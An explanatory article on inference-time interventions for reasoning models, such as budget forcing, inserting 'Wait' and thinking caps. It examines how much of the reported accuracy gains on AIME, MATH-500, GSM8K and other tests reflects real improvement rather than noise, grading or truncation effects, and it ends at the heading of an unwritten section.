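# Inference-time interventions on reasoning models: what accuracy gains without retraining show

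## How reasoning models answer, and two reasons they fail

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it gives a final answer. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025) made these models well known, mostly through their results in competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Since January 2025, researchers have reported that they can raise the accuracy of such models without further training. They change only how the model generates text, for instance by adding the word "Wait" when it is about to finish or by cutting its thinking short. A change like this, which leaves the model itself unaltered, is called an inference-time intervention. "Inference" means running a model, as opposed to training it.

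A gain in accuracy from such a change is harder to interpret. The model may already have been able to solve the extra problems, but its usual output made poor use of that ability. But the intervention may also have led the model to use more computation, the comparison may have been unfair, or the gain may be due to chance.

### From logits to text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models in the Qwen3 family, from Alibaba's Qwen team, work with a vocabulary of 151,669 of them, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Given the text so far, the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit. The computation runs on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards (235 billion of them in the largest Qwen3 model). A formula called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

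P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Suppose only three tokens have a meaningful chance of being chosen: "So" with a logit of 3, "Alternatively" with 2 and "Hmm" with 0. Their probabilities are about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. Software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. Before computing the probabilities, the software divides the logits by a setting called temperature. Low temperatures favour the most likely token, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the token with the highest logit, a method called greedy decoding.

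The software running this loop can append a word that the model never produced, and the next logits will depend on it just as they would on a sampled word. It can also edit the logits before sampling. Subtracting 3 from the logit of "Alternatively" in the example lowers its probability from 26% to under 2% without changing any weights. A third option is to stop the loop. These interventions require access to the generation process, so the experiments mostly use models whose weights anyone can download. Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, excluded closed models for lack of that access.

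### The thinking phase

A reasoning model's output has two parts. The thinking phase comes first, between start-of-thinking and end-of-thinking markers, and contains the model's attempts, checks and changes of plan. A tidier solution with the final answer follows.

Models learn this format in training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning between the markers. During training, responses grew steadily longer, the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent, and accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward did not penalize unnecessary text, so there is no particular reason to expect the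 model to reason concisely.

The software handles the markers like any other text, so it can insert or suppress them. Qwen3's developers used this to offer a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode with one set of weights. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the software turns thinking off by placing an empty thinking block at the start of the model's turn. The developers also trained Qwen3 to answer directly after an empty block, so the switch departs less from the model's training than it would in a model not trained this way.

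Four families of intervention work on the thinking phase:

- Budget forcing sets a minimum or maximum length of thinking, by suppressing or inserting the end-of-thinking marker.
- A thought-switching penalty makes words such as "alternatively" less likely for a set stretch of each line of thought.
- NoThinking fills the thinking phase with a dummy sentence, so that the model goes straight to its solution.
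- Early exit ends the thinking phase once a rule judges that the model has written enough.

### Quality defects and capability limits

A reasoning model's wrong answers broadly come from either quality defects or capability limits. A quality defect is a wrong answer caused by how the model used its thinking, on a question that its weights can solve within a comparable token budget. A capability limit is a wrong answer that no way of generating text from the same weights, within a stated budget, would reliably correct. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) made nearly the same distinction in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* when they asked why wrong answers contain so many changes of strategy. The model might find a promising approach but abandon it, or it might lack the understanding and try one useless approach after another.

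Three names for particular defects recur in the literature. Underthinking means leaving a promising line of thought before working it out; *SmartSwitch* (2025) adds the sensible qualification that switching is no fault in itself, only switching too early. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, split the opposite failing in two. In verbose overthinking the model goes on after it has reached a correct answer and still ends with that answer. In harmful overthinking it goes on and loses it. (Verbose overthinking wastes tokens but costs no accuracy, so only the harmful kind can produce a wrong answer.)

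Both definitions mention a budget, which can greatly affect accuracy. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems, with a cap on total tokens. At 256 tokens, the model scored 87.5% with thinking switched off and 18.0% with it on. Of the thinking responses, 98.6% hit the cap, and the few that finished were all correct. Thinking mode matched non-thinking mode only when the cap was raised to 2,048 tokens.

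Under the definitions above, most of the thinking mode's failures at 256 tokens were not capability limits, because the same weights produced correct answers another way within the same token budget. But it would be odd to blame the model's reasoning for these failures, since an experimenter's cap cut it off before it finished.

Raising the cap on thinking tokens can also fix failures that seem to come from the model's weights. *Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation between agents that hold different information, tested Qwen-3.8-Flash on 216 episodes under each of three settings. Teams succeeded in 20.4% of episodes with thinking off, 30.6% with thinking capped at 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no cap. Many of the failures at 4,096 tokens were therefore due to the cap, not the weights. Going from no thinking to 4,096 tokens also helped in a way that had little to do with better reasoning,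 because timeouts fell from 75 to 41 while wrong actions rose from 97 to 109.

So it makes little sense to call a question "beyond" a model without specifying the budget and the method of generating text. Caldarella and colleagues similarly measure difficulty by the shortest stretch of reasoning after which a given model first produces the correct answer, and they stress that the result depends on the model as well as the question. One method that works reliably without giving the model the answer is enough to refute the claim that a failure is a capability limit. Because nobody can try every method, that claim is always provisional.

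In extreme cases the model does not answer at all. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) evaluated two small thinking models, from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, that never produced the end-of-thinking marker on a noticeable share of prompts. Without a cap on thinking, their scores were near zero. The evaluators set a limit of 32,000 thinking tokens, which they called generous but arbitrary. They applied it to every thinking model they tested, so a normal run of a reasoning model may already include an intervention.

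### Counting successes with pass@k

Since the software draws tokens at random, the same model can get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Researchers describe this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Ma and colleagues use the standard estimate. Generate n answers to a question, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

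where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. The fraction is the share of picks that contain no correct answer. With 10 answers of which 3 are correct, pass@1 is 0.3. For k = 5 there are 252 possible picks, 21 of them without a correct answer, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The score on a benchmark is the average over its questions.

Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k. On a two-question test, one model might always solve the first question and never the second, while another solves each half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but at k = 10 the first model is still at 50% and the second is above 99%. The second model's wrong answers are plausible candidates for quality defects, although ten samples use ten times the tokens, so "within a comparable budget" needs a defined limit.

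Researchers disagree about how far a high pass@k shows ability. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) review work arguing that reinforcement learning adds no new ability, because it raises pass@1 but the base model, without that training, catches up when k is large. They also cite evidence that trained models produce solutions the base model never did. Correct guesses make pass@k harder still to interpret, to a degree that depends on the test.

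### Three test sets

Most of the experiments use some combination of three benchmarks. AIME 2024 contains the 30 problems from that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Experts with doctorates in the relevant field scored 69.7% on it, according to *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

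| Test set | Questions | Form of answer | One question is worth | Standard error of one run at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | whole number, 0–999 | 3.3 points | 9.1 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | multiple choice | 0.5 points | 3.6 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | mathematical answer | 0.2 points | 2.2 points |

Each benchmark has a weakness. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so eight random guesses include the right one 90% of the time, and a high pass@8 there proves very little. On AIME, even 64 random guesses at a problem would include the right number only about 6% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on MATH-500 in early 2025, which left about 14 wrong answers for any intervention to fix. AIME 2024 left the models of that time more room to improve, and much of the evidence rests on it, but it has few problems.

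### Sampling noise

The last column of the table comes from a textbook formula that Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. If a model's accuracy is p on n questions, the standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For a single run that scores 50% on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, the standard error is 0.091, so the 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy is about 32% to 68%. If two runs were entirely independent, they would have to differ by about 25 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

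The formula is less accurate for scores near 0% or 100%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulated data to show that the usual intervals tend to be too narrow on small tests, and they recommend Bayesian intervals or the older Wilson interval. For a score of 29 out of 30, the usual method gives a range of 90% to 103%, while the Wilson interval runs from 83% to 99%.

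Repeated runs vary about as much as this arithmetic implies. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) reran nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed for the random draws. They found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across their test sets, with the most variation on the smallest sets. In their final comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 averaged 52.3% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. The same model's standard deviation on MATH-500 was 0.3 points.

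Hochlehnert and colleagues advise averaging scores over at least ten runs on a test as small as AIME. Averaging reduces one of the two sources of error that Miller separates, the random variation in a model's answers to the same question. The other source is the choice of questions. A different 30 problems of the same general standard would have given a different score, and resampling the original 30 cannot show how different. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. For 30 problems, his formula gives a standard error of 9.1 points with one answer per problem, 5.9 with eight, and 5.3 with unlimited answers.

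Averaging eight samples per problem, a common choice, still gives scores that vary between runs on the same thirty problems. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports three such averages for one small Qwen3 model on AIME 2024, at 43.8%, 47.5% and 42.9%. Pass@k varies even more when k equals the number of samples, because each problem then counts only as solved or unsolved. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), 16 repeats of an eight-sample evaluation on the same test had a standard deviation of 2.0 points for pass@1 and 5.5 for pass@8. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) says this kind of variance on AIME 2025, another 30-problem set, explains discrepancies between the scores that different groups have published for the same models.

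Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling, and Muennighoff and colleagues evaluated their model that way by default. But it also turns a problem that the model would solve 55% of the time when sampling into a certain success, and one it would solve 45% of the time into a certain failure. Miller warns that this can simply move the uncertainty into the choice of questions, where averaging repeated answers cannot reduce it. In one of his examples, greedy decoding triples that part of the variance.

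Studies of interventions run the same model on the same questions with and without the change. Hard problems tend to be hard in both conditions, so comparing results problem by problem cancels much of the error from the choice of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates that on HumanEval, a programming test of 164 questions, an unpaired comparison of single runs can detect only differences of about 11 points or more, while using both pairing and averaging lowers that threshold to between 2 and 4. This requires everything else to stay the same. Hochlehnert and colleagues saw AIME 2024 scores shift by 6 to 8 points when they ran the same model on different computing clusters, and by up to 15 across temperature settings, so comparing against a baseline copied from another paper can show a gain even if the intervention has no effect.

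## Budget forcing: adding "Wait" or cutting the thinking short

Budget forcing became known through one result on AIME 2024. In January 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues reported that their model, s1-32B, scored 50.0% when it stopped thinking on its own and 56.7% when the software kept it from stopping, a gain of two problems out of 30. The same group obtained both scores with the same weights and problems, so the baseline is fair in those respects.

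### The two halves of the method

The researchers built s1-32B by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model without a long thinking phase, for 26 minutes on 1,000 hard questions. Each question came with a chain of thought and a solution from a Google reasoning model. The researchers graded only 53.6% of those solutions as correct, but kept the wrong ones because they cared more about capturing the reasoning process. The training raised the AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0%, much more than budget forcing added later. It is not part of the intervention, though, because it changed the model's weights.

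To enforce a maximum length, the software counts the thinking tokens and appends the end-of-thinking marker when the count reaches the limit. It can also append "Final Answer:" to make the model commit to an answer. A forced answer is the answer a model gives when the software interrupts its thinking.

To enforce a minimum length of thinking, the software blocks the end-of-thinking marker when the model is about to produce it, usually appends "Wait" instead, and lets the model continue. It can repeat this as many times as the experimenter chooses.

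Muennighoff and colleagues illustrate budget forcing with the question of how many r's are in "raspberry". The model went through the word letter by letter but skipped an r, giving "y" as the eighth letter instead of the ninth, and counted two r's. When it was about to stop, the software blocked the end-of-thinking marker and appended "Wait". The model then went back to the question, spelled the word out again and found three r's.

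The software adds "Wait" whether or not the first answer was right, so accuracy goes up only if the model corrects wrong answers more often than it changes right answers to wrong ones.

### How the researchers measured success

Muennighoff and colleagues ran each method at several lengths of thinking and plotted accuracy against the number of thinking tokens. If f(a) is the accuracy of a run that used a tokens, their three metrics are:

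- Control is the share of runs whose length stayed within the limits that the researchers had set.
- Scaling is the average slope of the curve, meaning the average of (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a) over all pairs of runs in which b is longer than a.
- Performance is the highest accuracy that any of the runs reached.

They compared budget forcing with several ways of asking for a given length in the prompt, and with rejection sampling, which draws answers until one is short enough. The slopes below appear to be in percentage points per thousand tokens.

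| Method, on AIME 2024 | Control | Scaling | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | 100% | 15 | 56.7% |
| Token limit stated in the prompt | 40% | −24 | 40.0% |
| Limit on the number of steps stated in the prompt | 60% | 3 | 36.7% |
| Prompt asking for short or long thinking | 50% | 25 | 36.7% |
| Rejection sampling | 100% | −35 | 40.0% |

The prompts worked badly for understandable reasons. The model could not count its own tokens reliably, even after training to do so. When the researchers limited the number of steps, the model wrote fewer but longer steps, and the total hardly changed. (The slope of 25 for short or long thinking rests on only two runs.)

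Two of these metrics make budget forcing look better than it is. Performance is the best score from five runs, selected and reported on the same 30 problems, so it will tend to come from a run that was slightly lucky. Scaling averages the slope over the whole curve, including lengths far below what the model would normally use. A model that scores 50% with its usual 7,000 tokens of thinking and 0% when a cap stops it at 500 would have a slope of nearly 8 points per thousand tokens, even though the cap only lowered its accuracy.

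### Where the two problems came from

The paper contains enough separate scores to split the gain into parts. One comparison includes a row called "no extrapolation", whose scores on all three tests match those the researchers report elsewhere for a cap of about 30,000 thinking tokens. That row therefore already includes the cap, which is half of budget forcing. The table compares its scores with those from no intervention and gives the number of correct answers in brackets.

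| Setting | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No budget forcing | 50.0% (15) | 92.6% (463) | 56.6% (112) |
| Cap of about 30,000 tokens | 50.0% (15) | 93.0% (465) | 57.6% (114) |
| Marker blocked twice, no word added | 50.0% (15) | 90.2% (451) | 55.1% (109) |
| "Alternatively" twice | 50.0% (15) | 92.2% (461) | 59.6% (118) |
| "Hmm" twice | 50.0% (15) | 93.0% (465) | 59.6% (118) |
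| "Wait" twice | 53.3% (16) | 93.0% (465) | 59.6% (118) |
| Headline result | 56.7% (17) | 93.0% (465) | 59.6% (118) |

On MATH-500, the cap accounts for the whole gain of two questions. Muennighoff and colleagues explain that it lets the model finish with a best guess when its thinking is stuck in an endless loop. On GPQA Diamond, the cap accounts for two of the six extra questions and the added words for the other four, whichever of the three words the software used. On AIME, the cap made no difference. Adding "Wait" twice gained one problem and adding either of the other words gained none, so the second problem in the headline result presumably came from a run with more than two "Wait"s.

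These are very small numbers of questions. At best, "Wait" fixed two AIME problems and spoiled none. If the word had no effect on accuracy, and each changed answer was equally likely to get better or worse, both changes would still be improvements a quarter of the time. The same calculation for four questions on GPQA Diamond gives about 6%. The paper gives no confidence intervals for "Wait", but in its comparison of training sets, a difference of one AIME problem has an interval from −13 to +20 points.

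The row with no added word is a useful control because the model did extra thinking without being prompted to reconsider. Its AIME score stayed the same, but it got five fewer questions right on GPQA Diamond and 14 fewer on MATH-500. If the extra tokens helped by themselves, these scores should have risen. So the added words probably have some effect, though their benefit over the plain cap is too small to be sure of.

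The researchers blocked the end-of-thinking marker two, four and six times, and accuracy on AIME had levelled off by six. Too many interruptions could send the model into repetitive loops, and its context window set another limit. The researchers suggested rotating through different words, penalizing repeated tokens or raising the temperature.

### Why short samples can do better

With rejection sampling, accuracy fell as the limit on thinking length rose, the opposite of the trend with budget forcing. Muennighoff and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1 until the thinking was shorter than the limit. At the strictest limit, 3,500 tokens, this took an average of 655 attempts per problem. At the loosest, 16,000 tokens, the first attempt was usually short enough.

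They hypothesize that short samples tend to be the ones in which the model was on the right track from the beginning, while long samples contain mistakes and backtracking. They looked at one problem that the model solved with a 4,000-token limit but not with an 8,000-token limit. In the short sample it went straight to the right approach, and in the longer one it backtracked a lot.

Rejection sampling discards the long attempts and keeps the easy ones, whereas a cap stops an attempt that was going badly halfway through. Short answers can therefore be more accurate on average even if cutting any individual attempt short makes it worse, so their accuracy doesn't show that cutting long thinking short improves it. The 655 attempts also used a lot of compute.

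Greedy decoding produced the 50.0% baseline, while sampling at temperature 1 scored at most 40.0% at every token limit tested. The highest limit, 16,000 tokens, is close to ordinary sampling. The decoding method therefore changed the score by at least ten points, more than the headline gain from budget forcing, though some of that difference is noise because each problem was answered only once.

### The cap makes most of the curve

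Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, tested the two parts of s1's budget forcing separately: adding "Wait" and cutting the thinking short. He included models with and without training on long chains of thought, and ran all of his tests on AIME 2024.

To test the maximum token limit, he compared s1 with DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model from which s1 was made. He started each model at a limit it rarely exceeded and then lowered the limit, usually by half each time. For s1 the limits went from 8,000 tokens down to 500. Accuracy rose with the limit for all four models, the pattern that Muennighoff and colleagues had presented as test-time scaling, even though the two Qwen models had not been trained on long chains of thought.

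The curve has this shape because problems need solutions of different lengths, so each lower limit cuts off more answers that would have been correct. In the ordinary Qwen models, answers started to go wrong once the limit was about 100 tokens below what the solution needed. s1 could still answer correctly with only a third of its original output, probably because long chains of thought contain so much repetition and checking.

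Wu contrasts this with the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, where longer thinking came with scores that the model could not reach before. A cap only limits how long the model thinks, and removing it returns the model to its original performance. I think this means that most of the s1 curve's slope measures the harm done by stopping early, and that only the last few points, where the software adds "Wait", could show an ability that the model's usual output left unused.

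Wu also looked at published outputs from s1 with up to seven "Wait"s. The answers to most problems never changed. With two "Wait"s, the model solved one problem it had missed with one "Wait" but missed another it had solved. The score went up at the fourth "Wait" and down at the fifth because the answer to a single problem kept changing. In a simpler example he gives, a model asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger answers wrongly, corrects itself after one "Wait" and goes back to the wrong answer after the next.

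So the size of the gain depends on when the experimenter stops, and an experimenter who does not know the right answers has no way to choose the best moment. (Stopping rules that read the model's confidence try to get around this.)

Wu also measured how often other models repeated themselves. He ran four models three times each at temperature 0.7, adding "Wait" twice, and excluded one run in which DeepSeek-V3 produced nonsense.

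| Model | Accuracy: start, one "Wait", two "Wait"s | Same answer after the second "Wait" | Same response, word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3%, 30.0%, 30.0% | 98.3% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3%, 14.4%, 15.6% | 87.8% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6%, 16.7%, 18.9% | 82.0% | 1.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8%, 77.8%, 77.8% | 97.8% | 55.6% |

The last model is the only one here trained directly on DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, and its accuracy did not change. The largest gain, for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, was three more correct answers in 90 attempts. Often the model wrote something like "Let's re-check this" and then copied its earlier solution. Raising the temperature to about 2 made exact copies rarer, but accuracy fell to near zero for the two Qwen instruction models at the start, and most models still gave the same answers. A penalty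 on repeated tokens hardly helped, since the models were repeating entire responses.

Wu's repetition rates for the models other than s1 may overstate the problem for budget forcing itself. Wu worked with these models through an interface, adding "Wait" after a complete response and sending the whole conversation back. Muennighoff and colleagues inserted the word before the thinking phase had closed. A model that has already given a finished solution may be more inclined to repeat it. This concern does not apply to the oscillation in s1's own outputs.

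### Accuracy that rises and then falls

"Wait" has a clearer effect with small models and easier questions. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024 to test three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs.

They had two main protocols. In "Wait & Think more", the software blocks the end-of-thinking marker and adds "Wait" a chosen number of times, with no limit except the model's maximum of 32,000 tokens. In "Exact thinking tokens", it keeps adding "Wait" until the thinking reaches a precise length, from 256 to 16,384 tokens, and then ends it. The exact protocol therefore combines both halves of budget forcing. (An appendix repeats the work with a minimum length and finds a similar decline.)

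Under the "Wait & Think more" protocol, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 82.2% with 385 thinking tokens to 87.3% with 1,100, then fell to 70.3% with 15,980. In one example, a question about a house renovation, the model correctly answers that the profit is $70,000. It gives the same answer after 5,000 tokens of thinking, but after 12,000 it answers that there is a loss of $10,000.

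Ghosal and colleagues argue that even the rise is largely an illusion. Their explanation treats the model's answers as points on a line, spread around an average in a bell curve with variance σ². The reward is another bell curve, with variance ρ², centred a distance d away. The expected reward is then

1/√(2π(σ² + ρ²)) × exp(−d² / (2(σ² + ρ²)))

If the answers are tightly bunched in the wrong place, spreading them out makes some of them land near the target, but spreading them too far makes most of them miss again. Suppose the average answer is a distance d = 2 from the target, and the reward around the target has width ρ = 0.5. The expected reward is then about 0.01 when the spread of the answers, σ, is 0.5, 0.12 when σ is 1.9, and 0.07 when σ is 5. It is highest when σ² + ρ² = d². If the average answer is already within ρ of the target, any further spread lowers the expected reward.

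On this view, "Wait" only makes the answers more varied. To test this, the researchers sampled several answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy, which is zero when all the answers are the same and rises as they vary more. For the smallest model on GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 with ordinary thinking to 2.79 after 6,136 tokens. On MATH-500, entropy first rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy improved by 1.5 points, then rose to 3.0 as accuracy fell.

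The measurements fit the decline well, but I do not find the explanation of the rise convincing. Near misses on word problems earn no partial credit. If "Wait" changed answers at random, a model that was right 82% of the time would lose accuracy immediately, because it has many right answers to lose and a random number is almost never correct. Instead, the model gained five points over about 1,300 questions, where each score has a standard error of only about one point. The early "Wait"s must have changed wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse. That could be real correction, or some other change that the grader marks as correct.

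Adding "Wait" repeatedly was a poor use of tokens. Ghosal and colleagues used the same budget to generate many separate chains of thought and took the most common final answer. With 16,000 tokens on GSM8K, this raised the smallest model's accuracy by 10.1 points over ordinary thinking, while repeated "Wait"s lowered it by 11.8. Muennighoff and colleagues had drawn the opposite conclusion about voting, because 64 votes from the original Qwen model did not match s1-32B. But s1-32B had extra training that the original model lacked. Ghosal and colleagues compared the methods on the same model, and their result suggests that many of its wrong answers were on questions it usually gets right. At 385 tokens per chain, though, 16,000 tokens allow about 40 attempts, so voting's gain over ordinary thinking was not measured at equal budgets.

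### Training a better word than "Wait"

If the added word matters, "Wait" may not be the best choice. Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025), in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, added a new token to the vocabulary and trained it to extend the model's thinking. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. They started with the embedding for "Wait" and adjusted it by reinforcement learning on 40,000 mathematics questions, leaving every other weight in the model unchanged. They rewarded the model for a correct answer and, separately, for putting the answer in the required box.

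This method took about five days of training per model, so it is not purely an inference-time intervention. But its comparison with ordinary words is the most careful test of "Wait" in this group of studies. The researchers used the same three small models as Ghosal and colleagues, sampled 64 answers to every AIME problem, and reported standard errors. The table gives the scores with a limit of 9,216 tokens and up to three forced continuations. The GSM8K scores are for a corrected version with 1,209 questions.

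| Model and setting | AIME 2024 | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, no added token | 23.9% | 78.1% | 79.9% |
| Qwen 1.5B, "Wait" | 23.9% | 80.1% | 81.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B, learned token | 24.1% | 83.7% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 7B, no added token | 46.1% | 88.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen 7B, "Wait" | 47.2% | 91.7% | 92.2% |
| Qwen 7B, learned token | 46.8% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| Llama 8B, no added token | 35.7% | 78.4% | 79.6% |
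| Llama 8B, "Wait" | 38.4% | 84.9% | 86.0% |
| Llama 8B, learned token | 41.3% | 93.8% | 90.0% |

The standard errors are 0.7 to 0.9 points on AIME and under half a point almost everywhere else, so the gains from adding "Wait" on GSM8K and MATH-500 are real for all three models. On AIME, the test that made the technique famous, it had no measurable effect on the two Qwen models but raised the Llama model's score by 2.7 points.

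The token limit may be one reason. A run that uses all 9,216 tokens before the model tries to stop never gets a "Wait", and hard problems produce many such runs. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model boxed its answer on only 71% of its attempts at AIME 2024, compared with 99% on GSM8K, which suggests that many AIME runs ended unfinished. The AIME result is therefore weak evidence about what "Wait" would do without a token limit.

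Among these studies, the Llama result on GSM8K is the strongest sign of a quality defect. Accuracy rose from 78.4% to 93.8% with the addition of a single new embedding and no change to any other weight. One embedding can store little mathematical knowledge, so the model must already have had most of what it needed to solve those grade-school problems. The token also made the model think longer, so some of the gain came from additional computation.

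Ringel and colleagues also found that the grading method can create or hide a gain. Automatic graders often look for the final answer in a particular format and mark anything else wrong. The smallest model used the required box on 83% of GSM8K questions without intervention and on 96% with the learned token. The learned token appeared to add 14.8 points under a grader that required the box, but the gain shrank to 5.6 when a second language model checked the answers that the first grader could not parse.

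Whether adding "Wait" raised or lowered measured accuracy on GSM8K depended on the grader. With the strict grader, accuracy fell from 66.0% to 62.9% because fewer answers were in the box. With the second check, it rose from 78.1% to 80.1%. Without knowing how a study extracted the answers, readers can't tell whether a small gain from "Wait" reflects better reasoning.

### Translation

Rechecking an answer can reveal a definite error more often in mathematics than in translation. In *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation*, Li, Ji and Tiedemann (2025) found that longer thinking had little benefit for translation. They tested Qwen3 and Cogito models with limits of up to 2,000 thinking tokens. Quality improved slightly between no thinking and about 100 tokens, then mostly stayed level.

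They also inserted a single "wait" when a model first tried to stop. Across eight models, two token limits and four quality measures, scores improved in only nine of 64 comparisons. The losses were mostly tiny. On the two measures in which another model graded translations from 0 to 100, no score changed by more than about 0.6 points. The consistency of the losses is some evidence of real harm, but the 64 comparisons are far from independent because they come from the same translations.

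Extra thinking was more useful when the model had a draft to correct. Li and colleagues had the Qwen3 models translate without thinking and then revise their own work. For models between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, revising without thinking often left the translation no better or made it worse, but revising with 500 or 1,000 tokens of thinking improved it. The smallest model's results were erratic, and the largest model improved its drafts even without thinking. Part of this gain may have little to do with revision, because the models wrote their drafts without thinking, and thinking also slightly improved direct translation.

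A few models had special training on literary translation. On text like their training data, their translation quality rose until the limit reached about 500 tokens. Above that, they stopped using the extra tokens and quality levelled off. On long literary documents of a different kind, they kept using more tokens but did not consistently improve.

### Questions of fact

Factual questions are a harder case for longer thinking, because a model cannot work out a person's date of birth if it never learned it. In experiments that ran until March 2026, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*) tested 14 models on three sets of factual questions without access to outside sources. They used budget forcing with up to 12 "Wait"s on five models with downloadable weights, from the R1-Distill and Qwen3 families. For most of the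 others, they used the developers' own settings for reasoning effort or thinking budget.

Accuracy fluctuated without a trend in the models given extra "Wait"s. Of the other models, o4-mini used more than eight times as many thinking tokens at its highest setting with almost no change in accuracy. Google's Gemini 2.5 models gained over 6 points on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, when the thinking limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but gained nothing more at 2,048. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gain to unfinished thinking at the low limits, the same effect that Wu found in s1. Some thinking can still help with factual questions, since GPT-5 answered 41.4% of SimpleQA correctly at low effort and 20.1% with almost no thinking.

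Longer thinking often increased hallucination, which the researchers define as the share of all questions the model answered incorrectly. They instructed most models to say "I don't know" if unsure. On SimpleQA, raising reasoning effort from low to high increased hallucination by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined to answer at low effort.

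The same mechanism can work in reverse. Adding "Wait" lowered R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's hallucination rate on SimpleQA by 12 points. But in 88.8% of the cases where a wrong answer disappeared after two "Wait"s, the model switched to "I don't know", and it found the right answer only in the rest. Longer thinking mainly changed how willing the models were to answer. A benchmark that reports only accuracy would not show this change, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" score the same.

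Zhao and colleagues also see signs of confirmation bias. In one case, gpt-oss-20b first wrote that an event was "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details, and ended up fairly sure of the wrong date. They also report that the model's wrong final answers first appeared 45.7% of the way through its thinking at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. But the thinking at high effort was more than eight times as long, so the wrong answers probably appeared after more tokens, which weakens this evidence. The invented details are better evidence, though they come from a small number of examples.

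The paper adds a mathematical argument for why more thinking cannot supply a missing fact. Let A be the correct answer, M the trained model, T all the text it generates about the question, and R its final answer. The mutual information I(A; R) measures how much R tells you about A. Since the model writes T without looking anything up, and R depends only on the question and T,

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M)

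No amount of generated text can contain more information about the answer than the model already had. If there are m equally likely answers, a standard result called Fano's inequality turns this into a limit on accuracy:

probability of error ≥ 1 − (I(A; M) + log 2) / log m

For a birthday with 365 possible dates, about which the model knows nothing, the formula gives an error rate of at least 88%. (Pure guessing would be wrong 99.7% of the time, so the bound is loose.)

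This is an unusually strong capability limit because the argument applies to every method that uses the model alone. But nobody can easily measure how much information a model has about a particular fact. The argument also doesn't apply to facts that the model has stored but fails to recall, where longer thinking could still help.

In a last experiment, GPT-5-mini used a search tool to answer 200 questions that required hard-to-find information. With the tool, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut hallucination from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as many thinking tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised hallucination by more than 10 points.

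## Penalties on switching between solution strategies

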